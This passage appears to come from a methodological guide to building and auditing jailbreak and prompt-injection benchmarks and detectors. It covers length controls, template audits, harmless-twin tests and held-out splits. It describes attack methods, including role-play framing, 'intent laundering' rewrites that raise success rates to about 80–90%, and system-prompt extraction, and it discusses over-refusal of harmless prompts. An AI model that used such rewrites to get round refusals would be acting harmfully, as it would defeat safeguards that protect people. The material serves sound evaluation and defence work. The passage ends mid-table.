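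The account's other explanation for such older models is that the published prompt happens to combine length, structure and framing in a way that is effective at producing violations. This could also explain the results for newer models. Researchers publish a prompt like this because it produced striking misbehaviour, and most rewrites of an unusually effective prompt will probably be less effective. Comparing the published prompt with equally effective unpublished ones would help to separate the two explanations.

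### Counting tokens

The first control is an accurate token count. A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens for a particular model, and different tokenizers can split the same text differently. The differences are usually small for plain English but can be large for encoded text and less widely used languages. The same encoding attack could therefore count as short for one model and medium-length for another.

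Researchers don't always adjust prompt lengths for each model's tokenizer. *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness* (2026) matched emotional and neutral prompts at averages of 457 and 453 tokens with Llama 2's tokenizer, but also ran them on Llama 3.1, which has a different one. Hadeliya and colleagues adjusted their random padding for DeepSeek-V3.1's tokenizer but not for the other models', and warn that the token counts may have drifted.

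The builder should count the tokens in each complete input, including any system prompt, under several tokenizers and record the highest and lowest counts. When a company hasn't released its tokenizer, a character count is a rough substitute.

### Length bands and their limits

The next step is to sort the prompts into length bands. The invented benchmark could define short prompts as up to 80 tokens, medium as 120 to 200 and long as 280 to 400, and require each prompt to stay within its band under every tokenizer. The gaps keep the bands distinct.

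Prompt families can differ in length even within the same length band. For example, the role-play and persuasion families might each have the right number of long prompts, but those prompts might average 380 tokens for role-play and 290 for persuasion. The builder should compare the average and spread of prompt lengths across families within each band.

An upper limit also removes realistic prompts. A cap of 400 tokens would exclude WildJailbreak's longest prompts and any attack that depends on hiding a request in a long document. Ordinary data cleaning can have the same effect. Bennion and colleagues compared two standard rules for removing outliers and found that one removed many more long prompts, so they used the other.

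Shortening a long prompt to fit the cap is worse than excluding it, because the cut may remove the request. A better solution is to keep a set of realistic long prompts outside the 72 cells and report its results separately.

### Matching lengths across families

Matching is stricter than banding. For each role-play prompt, the builder finds or writes a counterpart in every other family. Each counterpart has the same seed request and pressure condition, and its length is within, say, 10% of the role-play prompt's. The families then have nearly the same distribution of lengths.

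Existing prompts are hard to match by length. HarmBench and the harmful part of WildJailbreak overlap only between 18 and 39 tokens. HarmBench's median is 17 tokens, so the matched plain requests would be among its longer ones, while the matched attacks would be among WildJailbreak's shortest. The comparison would control for length, but the results would be weak evidence about typical prompts from either set. The invented benchmark avoids this problem if its writers have a target length for each prompt from the start.

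Writing to a target length can distort the attacks. A role-play scene cut to 80 tokens may lack the detail it needs to work, and a direct request lengthened to 300 may include added explanations that make it more persuasive. People who haven't seen the target lengths can check whether the prompts read naturally.

### Adding neutral filler

Neutral filler is text that adds length without giving the model a reason to comply or refuse. It is most useful for measuring an added feature such as a pressure cue. Suppose a pilot for the invented benchmark runs 200 scenarios in three versions:

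| Version | Unsafe responses | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Filler of the same length as the cue | 32 of 200 | 16% |
| Urgency cue | 54 of 200 | 27% |

The filler alone adds 4 of the 15 points, so the cue accounts for the other 11. Without the filler version, the cue would seem to add all 15.

If replacing the filler with the cue turned 28 safe responses unsafe and 6 unsafe responses safe, Miller's paired method gives the 11-point effect a margin of about 5.5 points. If adding the filler turned 14 safe responses unsafe and 6 unsafe responses safe, the margin on its 4-point effect is about 4.3 points, so the true effect could be zero. These results would be good evidence that the cue matters but weak evidence that extra length does.

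*Rift* (2026) used filler in a study of deception in a small language model. The prompts that told the model to lie were longer than the honest ones, and the study's measure of internal activity depends on length. The researchers added repeated "Note:" tokens to the honest prompts until the lengths matched. The measure was still higher for all 20 lies, and the paper concludes that the separation between lies and honest answers was unchanged. But the average gap shrank by about a quarter, from 0.078 to 0.059.

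Repeated tokens are easy to count but don't resemble normal writing, and a model may react to that. Ordinary sentences can affect the response through their meaning. In a request to borrow a library book without a card, "The library has three floors and a small garden" is probably harmless filler, but "The library is short of staff this week" suggests a reason to skip the rules. Text on the same topic as the request can also alter the result, and Hadeliya and colleagues warn that related articles could increase refusals in categories such as fraud and disinformation.

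Even a bland instruction can affect a model. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a reminder designed to reduce a reasoning error with a placeholder of about the same length, which on some tasks just asked for a clear, properly formatted choice. Both changed the model's internal features related to structure and instructions, but only the real reminder substantially increased those related to analysis. Without the placeholder, researchers could easily have attributed all the changes to the reminder's content.

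The builder should write several fillers, put them where the cue would go, and try them on harmless requests first. If one filler changes the refusal rate much more than the others, its meaning is probably responsible. The builder can also expand the prompt's own wording instead of adding filler. *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026) compared prompts that explain persuasion strategies with longer paraphrases of a simpler prompt that never mention those strategies.

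Controlling for prompt length requires filler that is as long as the cue but doesn't contain it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that models refused more often when a prompt began by claiming legal authority. Paraphrases of the claim with the same length and style also increased refusals. Out of 200 prompts, Llama refused 11 with the original lawyer prefix and 12 with the paraphrase, while Apertus refused 34 and 57. This is good evidence that the effect doesn't depend on one exact wording. But both versions lengthen the prompt equally, so comparing them can't rule out an effect of length, whereas comparing them with an equally long prefix that makes no claim of authority could.

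### Regression as a last resort

If the prompts already exist and the builder can't rewrite them, a regression can adjust for length afterwards. Logistic regression models the log-odds of an unsafe response, where p is its probability:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b_family + c × log(length)

Here b_family is the effect of an attack family at a given length, and c is the effect of length. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) similarly uses logistic regression to estimate how much different features of a prompt contribute to refusals of harmless requests.

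The method works only if the families overlap in length. If all the role-play prompts are long and all the others are short, as in the earlier example, the regression will still produce a value for b_family. But that value assumes that the trend within each range of lengths continues across the gap between them, where there are no data.

The equation also assumes that risk only rises or only falls with length. Qwen 3's violation rate in the insider-trading experiment was near zero on much shorter variants, about 31% on the published prompt, and very low on much longer variants. A single coefficient for length could be close to zero on such data, and a reader might conclude that the three groups had similar rates. Separate terms for each length band would show the peak if every family has enough prompts in every band.

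Finally, length may be part of how an attack works. A role-play attack needs some words to set its scene, and WildJailbreak's prompts get longer as their writers combine more tactics. Adjusting for length therefore attributes some of the attack's effect to its length. The adjusted figure can show whether role-play works better than other attacks of equal length. To estimate how often role-play attacks succeed as people write them, the builder should use prompts of natural length without adjusting for length.

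## Auditing the set for template artefacts

Even a balanced prompt set can contain templates that nobody recorded, or stock words that appear in only one condition. Four checks can find such problems before release. The near-duplicate and cue-only checks need only the prompt text. The builder should run them first, because any prompt rewritten to fix a problem will need new model responses.

| Check | Result that should stop the release |
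|---|---|
| Near-duplicates | An attack family has fewer separate templates than planned |
| Cue-only classifier | Length, punctuation or stock words predict a prompt's label, and the cue isn't part of the attack |
| New frames | Rewording the frames changes the order of the models |
| Harmless twins | A model refuses harmless requests about as often as harmful ones in the same frame |

There is no accepted standard for these limits, so the builder should set the numbers before seeing any results. Checks that need model responses should use models the benchmark won't rank. Otherwise the builder may drop prompts that one of the ranked models handles badly.

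### Near-duplicates

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the usual measure is cosine similarity:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

Identical texts score 1, and unrelated texts usually score close to 0.

Golchin and Wetter calculated this similarity for every pair of requests in AdvBench and every pair in HarmBench. They counted a request as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other request reached a threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, about 89% of AdvBench's 520 requests were duplicates, and at 0.99, over 11% were. In HarmBench, 16% of the 200 requests were duplicates at 0.85.

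For comparison, they drew samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. At 0.85, about 6% of the larger sample and 3.5% of the smaller one were duplicates. Matching the sizes matters because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of prompts. The invented 720-prompt benchmark has 258,840 pairs, so even a rare coincidence will occur many times.

The comparison with maths problems isn't entirely fair, because requests about hacking are similar partly because they share a topic, whereas maths problems can be about apples or trains. Shared topics probably explain some of the duplicates at 0.85, but not the near-identical requests at 0.99.

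The choice of similarity threshold can change the result of an audit. When Golchin and Wetter removed duplicates at a threshold of 0.9, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207, but HarmBench kept all 200. They chose 0.9 because requests that scored above it had similar sentences and the same harmful purpose.

A builder can choose a threshold by having two people read a sample of pairs from each range of similarity, without seeing the scores, and mark those that share a template or a request. The results might look like this:

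| Similarity | Pairs read | Real duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 to 0.85 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.85 to 0.90 | 40 | 14 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 40 | 33 |
| Above 0.95 | 40 | 39 |

A threshold of 0.9 would be reasonable here, but it would miss the real duplicates just below it, which make up about a third of the pairs in that range. If the range has 200 pairs, about 70 are real duplicates, and it is worth reading all 200.

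The invented benchmark repeats its templates and seed requests on purpose. Each of the 144 templates appears in five prompts and each of the 120 seed requests in six, so 1,440 pairs of prompts share a template and 1,800 share a seed request. The builder should set these recorded pairs aside and look for similar prompts among the other 255,600 pairs. Some may be similar because, for example, two writers borrowed the same role-play scene from a public collection.

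Templates that turn out to be copies of one another should count as one. If merging them reduces the role-play family from 24 templates to 12, the effective sample size falls, and the margin of error at a 20% success rate grows from about 10 percentage points to 12. The builder should then write new templates before release.

### Shared templates with little shared text

Embeddings mostly reflect what a prompt is about, so they can miss a template shared by two different requests. Shared word sequences show copied wording better. A common measure divides the number of three-word sequences that appear in both prompts by the number that appear in either.

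Two prompts from the earlier letter template, one about "a leaking tap" and the other about "a broken boiler", each contain nine three-word sequences. They share 7 of the 11 distinct sequences, an overlap of 64%. If the writer describes each problem in 40 words instead of two, the overlap falls to about 8% although the frame is unchanged, so a check of the whole text would probably pass both prompts.

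The simplest remedy is to delete the seed request from each prompt and compare what remains. This is easy if the benchmark's files store seed requests separately from the attack wording.

An auditor can find templates that have been reworded with synonyms by replacing every word with its part of speech and searching for repeated sequences. Deleting the request doesn't help find these templates. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) defines a template by its sequence of parts of speech, so "Common knowledge suggests that X typically pairs with Y" and "Popular belief holds that X frequently associates with Y" share a template, although they have no three-word sequence in common. Short part-of-speech sequences recur in all English prose, so only long ones that are much rarer in ordinary text than in the benchmark are worth investigating.

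### Predicting the label from cues alone

A cue-only classifier predicts a prompt's label from a few superficial features, such as length, punctuation and the presence of certain stock words. In a set that mixes harmful and harmless prompts, the label is "harmful" or "harmless". In the invented benchmark, it could also be the pressure condition or the attack family.

Suppose a classifier that uses only token counts and exclamation marks identifies the correct pressure condition for 45% of prompts. With four equally common conditions, guessing would be right 25% of the time. If most of the exclamation marks are in the urgency prompts, a model that reacts to punctuation will seem sensitive to urgency. The builder can remove the marks and repeat the check.

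The classifier must be tested on templates that were absent from its training data, because it can score well on templates it has seen by memorising them. Retraining it many times, with the labels reshuffled each time, gives the range of scores that chance would produce.

Some cues are part of the attack. For example, a classifier should be able to identify encoded prompts by their odd characters, and removing those characters would remove the attack.

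Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that simple word counts separate many public safety datasets from harmless ones. They paired sets such as AdvBench and HarmBench with everyday instructions or factual questions. A naive Bayes classifier, which compares how often each word or short phrase appears in each group, was right 84% to 100% of the time. This is weak evidence of artefacts, because requests about crime would use different words from ordinary questions even in a well-made benchmark. The test is more informative when the harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics.

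Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, applied cue-only rules to recorded steps from models that act through software tools. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged steps that are really unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe steps that the rule flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One dataset comes from AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in outside content can mislead a model. The dataset has 1,220 steps, of which 352 are unsafe. AgentDojo's attacks put a marker around the inserted text. This marker appears before every unsafe step, but also before 321 of the 868 safe ones. Flagging every step that follows the marker gives an F1 of 0.687. Also requiring the current tool's name to start with one of 11 verbs, such as "send" or "delete", raises F1 to 0.802.

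A rule that gives each exact tool name its most common label did even better, reaching an F1 of 0.901 even with all the steps from one interaction kept together in either the training or the test data. Of the 51 tool names, 40 occur only in safe steps or only in unsafe ones. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger held out a whole domain, the F1 fell to 0.495. Only 17.3% of steps use a tool that also appears in another domain, so the tool in a held-out step was usually missing from the training data.

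Within a domain, the tool's name is almost enough to predict the answer, so a detector tuned on that domain could score well by learning the names. A builder needs both results, because someone who saw only the 0.495 might conclude that the dataset has no shortcut.

Even then, a strong cue doesn't prove a flaw. AgentDojo's marker indicates that text came from an untrusted source, which a careful detector should consider. Demirkiran and Ernstberger treat a high score as a reason for further tests. In the invented benchmark, the builder should stop the release only if the cue has no such role in the attack.

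### Misleading scores from unequal counts

The AgentHarm dataset in the same study has 525 unsafe steps and 206 safe ones. Labelling every step unsafe gives an F1 of 0.836, but its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on unsafe steps and on safe steps, is only 0.5, the same as guessing.

The steps are also unevenly spread. The 72 harmful interactions average 7.29 steps each and the 125 harmless ones 1.65, so a few long harmful interactions dominate any score that counts steps. Demirkiran and Ernstberger recalculated the score of TS-Guard, a model that checks tool calls before they run, with equal weight for each interaction. The baseline in the last row follows from the same counts:

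| | Every step counts equally | Every interaction counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard, balanced accuracy | 0.754 | 0.776 |
| TS-Guard, F1 | 0.902 | 0.719 |
| Always "unsafe", F1 | 0.836 | 0.535 |

TS-Guard's F1 falls by 0.18, mostly because a smaller share of the cases is unsafe, but its lead over the trivial rule grows from 0.07 to 0.18. A report on a cue-only classifier should therefore give balanced accuracy and the score of a trivial rule, and state whether it counts prompts, templates or conversations.

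### New frames for the same request

A paraphrase test keeps the seed request and changes the frame around it. The builder of the invented benchmark could take one prompt from each of the 144 templates and write three new versions with the same attack family, pressure condition and length band. Two reviewers should compare the requests before anyone runs the prompts, and the judge should score every response against the original seed request.

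These are hypothetical attack success rates for two models:

| | Original frames | New frames |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 22% |
| Model B | 12% | 31% |

Model B looks safer on the original frames but less safe on the new ones. Its developer may have trained it on the original templates or similar ones. The builder should not release the benchmark if the order changes like this, because the ranking depends on which wordings the builder chose.

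If both models' rates fell by half, the builder had probably picked unusually effective templates, and the ranking could still be correct.

An average can stay the same even if many individual results change. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals* (2025) tests groups of paraphrases with the same intent to find when a small change in wording turns an answer into a refusal. It points out that most earlier tests of unnecessary refusals score each prompt separately, so they measure how often a model refuses but not how much the refusals depend on wording. The builder can count the seed requests that get both safe and unsafe responses across the new frames. Running the original prompts several times shows how much of that variation is random.

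### Intent laundering

Golchin and Wetter ran a more drastic rewriting test, which they call intent laundering. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite harmful requests to remove alarming language while keeping their purpose and details. It replaced some words with neutral ones and moved some real-world situations into invented settings.

In the first version of the paper, from February 2026, the average attack success rate rose from 5.38% to 86.79% on AdvBench and from 13.79% to 79.83% on HarmBench. A later version covers ten models on each dataset and adds StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built:

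| Dataset | Requests | Original wording | After one rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter conclude that alarming words cause most of the refusals. Another possible explanation is that the rewriting changed the request or worked as a new attack.

There is fairly good evidence that the requests stayed the same after rewriting. The judge compared each response with the harmful purpose of the original request, and gave a safer rating if the rewrite had lost that purpose. The rule for success was also stricter, on paper, for rewritten requests, which needed a response that was both unsafe and of practical use, while original requests needed only an unsafe response.

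However, GPT-5.1 both wrote the rewrites and judged the responses. If it wrongly classified a rewrite as keeping the original purpose, it might repeat the mistake when judging the response. Golchin and Wetter compared its verdicts on 100 responses with the majority view of three human experts. The verdicts matched the majority view for 90% of responses on safety and 94% on practical use. The experts agreed with one another less often, on 82% and 77%. Errors of that size could shift the results by several points but couldn't produce an 84-point rise on AdvBench.

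The possibility that the rewriting is an attack is harder to dismiss. Putting a request in an invented setting resembles role-play, which often succeeds even when the wording is alarming. Golchin and Wetter turn the method into an attack by revising the failed rewrites, and it then succeeds on 90% to 100% of requests. The similar rise on StrongREJECT, which they didn't use to design the method, doesn't rule out an attack, because a good attack would also work on new requests.

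A crossed design could separate the effect of wording from the effect of setting. Researchers would test each request in all four combinations of original or neutral wording and real or invented setting. If neutral wording in a real setting produced most of the rise in compliance, alarming words would be the main reason for the refusals. If an invented setting with the original wording produced most of it, the study would mainly have shown that a known type of attack works.

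Rewriting a request in neutral language can remove real evidence as well as a superficial cue. An alarming word can be the clearest sign that a request is harmful, so a reader who saw only the neutral version might reasonably be less sure. Pairing the rewritten requests with harmless ones in equally neutral language would show whether models can still tell the two apart.

The results are therefore strong evidence that success rates on these datasets don't carry over to differently worded requests, but weaker evidence that alarming words alone explain the difference. The rankings don't carry over well either. On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from tied for the lowest success rate (0.5%) to the highest (89%) after the rewrite. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash also went from tied for lowest to highest. A builder who saw such changes in a draft benchmark should stop its release, whether or not alarming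 words alone explain them.

### Harmless requests in the same frame

The last check is to put harmless requests into the benchmark's templates. If a model refuses a role-play prompt that asks for a bread recipe, it is probably reacting to the role-play. Neuwinger and colleagues filled their template slots with harmless phrases for the same reason.

Wang and colleagues used this method on small classifiers trained to recognise harmful prompts from a language model's internal activity. They replaced the harmful content of four datasets with harmless content but kept the grammar and length, so a request about making a weapon might become one about making bread. The classifiers had been almost perfect on the original prompts but correctly classified only 8% to 37% of the harmless versions and flagged the rest as harmful.

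The researchers then paraphrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench to remove the original frame, and accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. This suggests that the frame caused most of the false alarms. But every prompt in that test was harmless, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 100%. A fuller test would also put harmful requests into the new frames.

These results are about detectors, and chat models may behave differently. The detectors were trained on harmful and harmless prompts from different collections, so the frame was an easy cue to learn. Chat models have more varied training, so the builder needs to test their refusals directly.

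### FORTRESS and its paired prompts

Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark covering weapons, political violence and crime, includes harmless pairs from the start. Each of its 500 public adversarial prompts has a harmless partner on a similar topic, such as a request for the history of a crime instead of a plan to repeat it.

Each adversarial prompt also has four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains dangerous information. Three model judges answer them, and the response's risk score is the percentage that get a "yes" from the majority. The over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refuses. These are some of the results as of September 2025:

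| Model | Average risk | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| o3-mini | 30.1 | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.4 | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku have nearly the same risk scores, but Haiku refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. A model that refused every prompt would have a perfect risk score of zero and an over-refusal score of 100%.

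Paired scores also help judge a change to a system. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) tested a model on the 500 pairs with and without its standard system message. The message raised the model's safety score, which is 100 minus the risk, from 58.4 to 67.0. With the message, the model refused only 3.6% of the harmless prompts, so the message added at most 3.6 points of over-refusal. Most of the 8.6-point gain in safety therefore probably didn't come from refusing everything more often.

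The harmless prompts in FORTRESS match the adversarial ones by topic, so they test whether a model avoids the subject, but they don't necessarily match in framing. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a related benchmark, describes its adversarial prompts as using tactics such as role-play and emotional appeal, and its harmless ones as having similar keywords or topics but clearly innocent intent. A model that refuses all role-play could do well on both halves of such a benchmark if the harmless prompts contain no role-play.

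The invented benchmark therefore needs harmless twins that keep the attack wording, pressure cue and length, and change only the seed request. One twin for each template would add 144 prompts. With 24 twins per family, the margin of error on a refusal rate near 50% is about 20 points, so only a large problem would be detectable.

Suppose two models give these results on the role-play family:

| | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless twins | Difference |
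|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| Model B | 80% | 10% | 70 points |

If every response that isn't a refusal is unsafe, the attack success rate is 10% for model A and 20% for model B, so A ranks as safer. But A refuses almost anything in this frame, so its score is weak evidence of whether it would refuse the same harmful requests in other words. The builder should replace these templates with frames in which A answers harmless requests, then test both models again.

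Refusing a harmless twin can be reasonable. People have ordinary reasons to ask for a story, but few to tell a model to ignore all its rules, so a developer might sensibly train a model to refuse any prompt containing that instruction. For attacks that use it, the builder can keep the templates and publish the twins' refusal rate beside the attack success rate.

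## Testing on unfamiliar sources, attacks and formats

A prompt set can pass all four checks and still give results that don't hold for prompts other people write. To test for this, the builder deliberately creates a distribution shift by keeping one kind of prompt out of training and tuning, then testing on it.

Researchers can test a language model's own responses, using the attack success rate, or they can test a detector, a classifier that labels each prompt as an attack or as harmless. Those who train a detector know every prompt in its training data, so they know which prompts are new to it. Outsiders rarely know what a chat model saw in its safety training, so most of the controlled evidence is about detectors.

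### What each split tests

| Held out | What a good test result is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Templates | The system copes with new wordings of known attacks |
| Seed requests | It copes with new requests in known frames |
| An attack family | It copes with a mechanism it hasn't met |
| A source dataset | It copes with another team's topics, formatting and labels |
| A subject domain | It copes with other vocabulary, such as legal language |
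| A format | It copes with the same text in another layout, such as a data file |

Randomly assigning individual prompts to training or testing does not test a detector on unfamiliar sources, attacks or formats. Suppose a small set has four attack templates with five prompts each, and a detector only memorises the templates in its training data. If a random half of the 20 attacks goes into training, there is a more than 90% chance that all four templates will be included, in which case the detector will catch every attack in the other half. If two whole templates go into training and the other two into testing, the detector will catch none of the test attacks.

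The invented 720-prompt benchmark would leak just as badly. If a random 80% of its prompts were used for training, an average of fewer than one of the 144 test prompts would use a template absent from training.

*DriftNet* (2026), which trains a detector for attacks on tool-using models, avoids this by keeping each task template in only one of its training, validation and test sets. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) faces a similar problem with classifiers that judge responses. Each question in its data has answers from 16 models, so a random split would put the same question on both sides of the split. The paper therefore keeps all the rows for a question together.

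Checking for shared wording isn't enough to rule out leakage between training and test data. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) compared four-word sequences and found no near-duplicates between its training and test texts, yet both sets use the same attack templates by design.

Holding out test questions matters even when nobody trains a model, because the benchmark's builders still tune the judge. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark of how readily AI tutors agree with mistaken pupils, keeps each family of related questions together when it splits them. In each subject, the builders used 18 families to refine the scoring rules and kept 42 for the published results.

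Holding out whole groups leaves few groups to test on. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reading forms, has only 11 templates in its test set. Two subject areas that supply 43% of the training templates have none in the test set, so the results don't cover those areas.

### New content and new attacks

Detector studies usually report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

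Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Model's Tell*, tested detectors for queries that try to make a model reveal confidential text, such as its system prompt. They held out 30% of the confidential texts and 30% of the attack templates, which gives four test sets. These are the AUCs of two detectors that use the model Llama 4 Scout:

| Test set | Baseline | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Known texts, known attacks | 0.983 | 0.976 |
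| New texts, known attacks | 0.986 | 0.947 |
| Known texts, new attacks | 0.557 | 0.974 |
| New texts, new attacks | 0.545 | 0.950 |

The baseline measures how predictable the last 20 tokens of the input are to the model. The new method adds a sentence saying that the model will reveal the confidential text, and measures how predictable that sentence is. The baseline probably learned how the known attacks end, which would explain why it still worked on new confidential texts but did little better than chance on new attacks. A researcher who had held out only the confidential texts would have chosen the baseline, which is the worse detector.

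Llama 4 Scout is the extreme case. Across the 11 models Zhang and colleagues tested on system prompts, the baseline's AUC on new attacks ranged from 0.557 to 0.903.

Leaks can also have only a small effect. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested a detector of false answers to questions about scientists. The detector's AUC was 0.917 when questions about the same person could appear in both the training and test sets, and 0.908 when they couldn't.

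If the builder of the invented benchmark held out 30% of the templates and 30% of the seed requests, only about 65 of the 720 prompts would combine a new template with a new request. With so few prompts, the margin of error at a 20% success rate would be at least 10 points.

### Holding out a whole dataset

In Zhang and colleagues' study, the new attack templates came from the same two collections as the known ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used a harder test, leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. He gathered 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, and merged two that shared a system prompt, leaving 17. He then trained a detector on 16 datasets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

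The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. For comparison, Fomin used ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts at random into five parts and tests on each part in turn.

| Language model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset held out | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
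| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The datasets' official test sets didn't reveal the problem, because their prompts came from the same sources as the training data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC on these test sets was 0.997. On one dataset, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set but 69.1% when Fomin held out the whole dataset. On another, the drop was only 1.2 points.

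One likely reason for the drop is that a detector can learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, such as office e-mails, so a detector can label those prompts correctly just by recognising their dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the model's internal activity with 89% to 97% accuracy, depending on how Fomin represented that activity.

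This is only part of the explanation, because accuracy still dropped by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix attacks and harmless prompts. Removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin doesn't claim that those features cause the gap.

The results also depend on which other datasets remain in training. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench, the two sets of plain harmful requests, one at a time, the detector caught an average of 71.1% of their prompts. When he held out both, it caught 44.6%. For jailbreaks, accuracy was 70.8% when he held out one dataset at a time and 69.8% when he held out the whole category. A test can therefore be too easy if a dataset similar to the held-out one remains in training, though in Fomin's data this mattered mainly for plain requests.

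The detector caught 90.8% of AdvBench's requests but only 42.8% of HarmBench's, even though both datasets contain the same kind of prompt. If Fomin had tested on a single held-out dataset, the result would have been misleading, whichever dataset it was.

### Why balancing the training data didn't help

Fomin tried seven ways to close the gap. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the overall result on held-out datasets:

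| Change to training | Effect |
|---|---|
| Weight datasets in inverse proportion to their size | −1.0 |
| The same, using the square root of their size | −0.5 |
| Balance the attack categories | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and harmless prompts within each dataset | 0.0 |
| Penalise the detector for features that identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the parts of the internal activity that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
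| Remove features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma-3-27B only) | +0.7 |

None of these methods came near closing the gap. Removing the information that identifies datasets made the results worse overall, probably because some of it also helps identify attacks. Fomin says he didn't search every setting, so a better version of one of the methods might close more of the gap.

The failure of the weighting methods is unsurprising, because weights change how much each existing prompt counts but add no new wordings, formats or sources. If all of a category's prompts come from two datasets, giving that category more weight makes the detector rely more on those datasets.

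A balanced benchmark, with equal numbers of prompts in all 72 cells, allows a fair comparison between attack families or lengths, but the balance doesn't make a detector trained on those prompts any better at recognising attacks from other sources.

### Missed attacks and false alarms

A detector can fail on unfamiliar prompts by missing attacks or by flagging harmless text, and a combined score conceals which. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, report the two separately for detectors of prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. They kept every source example in the same split as its paraphrases, trained three detectors, and then tested them on specialised subjects. These are the results for two of them, a small neural network called DistilBERT and a simpler model based on word frequencies:

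| Subject | DistilBERT: attacks caught | DistilBERT: false alarms | Word model: attacks caught | Word model: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Finance | 100.0% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Computer code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

DistilBERT's combined F1 score for all four subjects was 0.889, even though it missed most attacks in code and flagged a quarter of harmless legal texts. The legal figure is imprecise, with a standard deviation of 20 points across five training runs.

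GPT-4o-mini wrote all the attacks, while the harmless texts came from existing collections, such as court documents. The detectors may therefore have succeeded partly by telling the two kinds of writing apart.

Shire and Kim tested a change of format by putting prompts inside a data format, surrounding them with other text or adding an official-looking opening. Their three detectors then flagged 78% to 81% of the harmless prompts. However, these prompts came from a deliberately difficult set of harmless texts about security, and the detectors had already flagged 38% to 47% of that set in its original form. If the reformatted prompts were typical of the set, the new formats added roughly 30 to 45 percentage points.

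False alarms like these can make a detector unusable, because most of the text a deployed system receives is harmless. Shire and Kim calculate that if one input in 1,000 is an attack, about 93% of the prompts their best detector flags will be false alarms, even though its F1 on the ordinary test set is 0.988.

They also tried to fix the problem with better training data, by adding 419 harmless prompts that resemble attacks. The share of harmless prompts that each detector flagged changed as follows:

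| Detector | Test prompts written for the benchmark | Test prompts from public collections |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% to 0.1% | 31.4% to 31.0% |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% to 1.2% | 46.1% to 39.0% |

A builder who tested only on prompts from the same source as the added training prompts would have concluded that the problem was solved. Increasing the number of added prompts from 100 to 419 did not steadily improve results on the public collections. Shire and Kim did not test whether adding training prompts from similar public sources would work better.

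### From 91% to 34%: a guardrail on new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guardrails on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 that he wrote for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have been overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on their prompts, though he says the study can't prove this.

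Novelty is only one possible explanation for the 57-point drop. Another is chance, which is easy to reject. Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for the new prompts. The true margin is probably larger, because prompts by one author may resemble one another, but it would still be only about 21 points if the 145 prompts gave only as much information as 20 independent ones.

A second possibility is the mix of prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through will therefore seem to do worse on the new set even if it handles each kind of prompt equally well in both. The size of this effect follows from each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts:

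| Guardrail | Public | New | Drop in points | Drop expected from the mix alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
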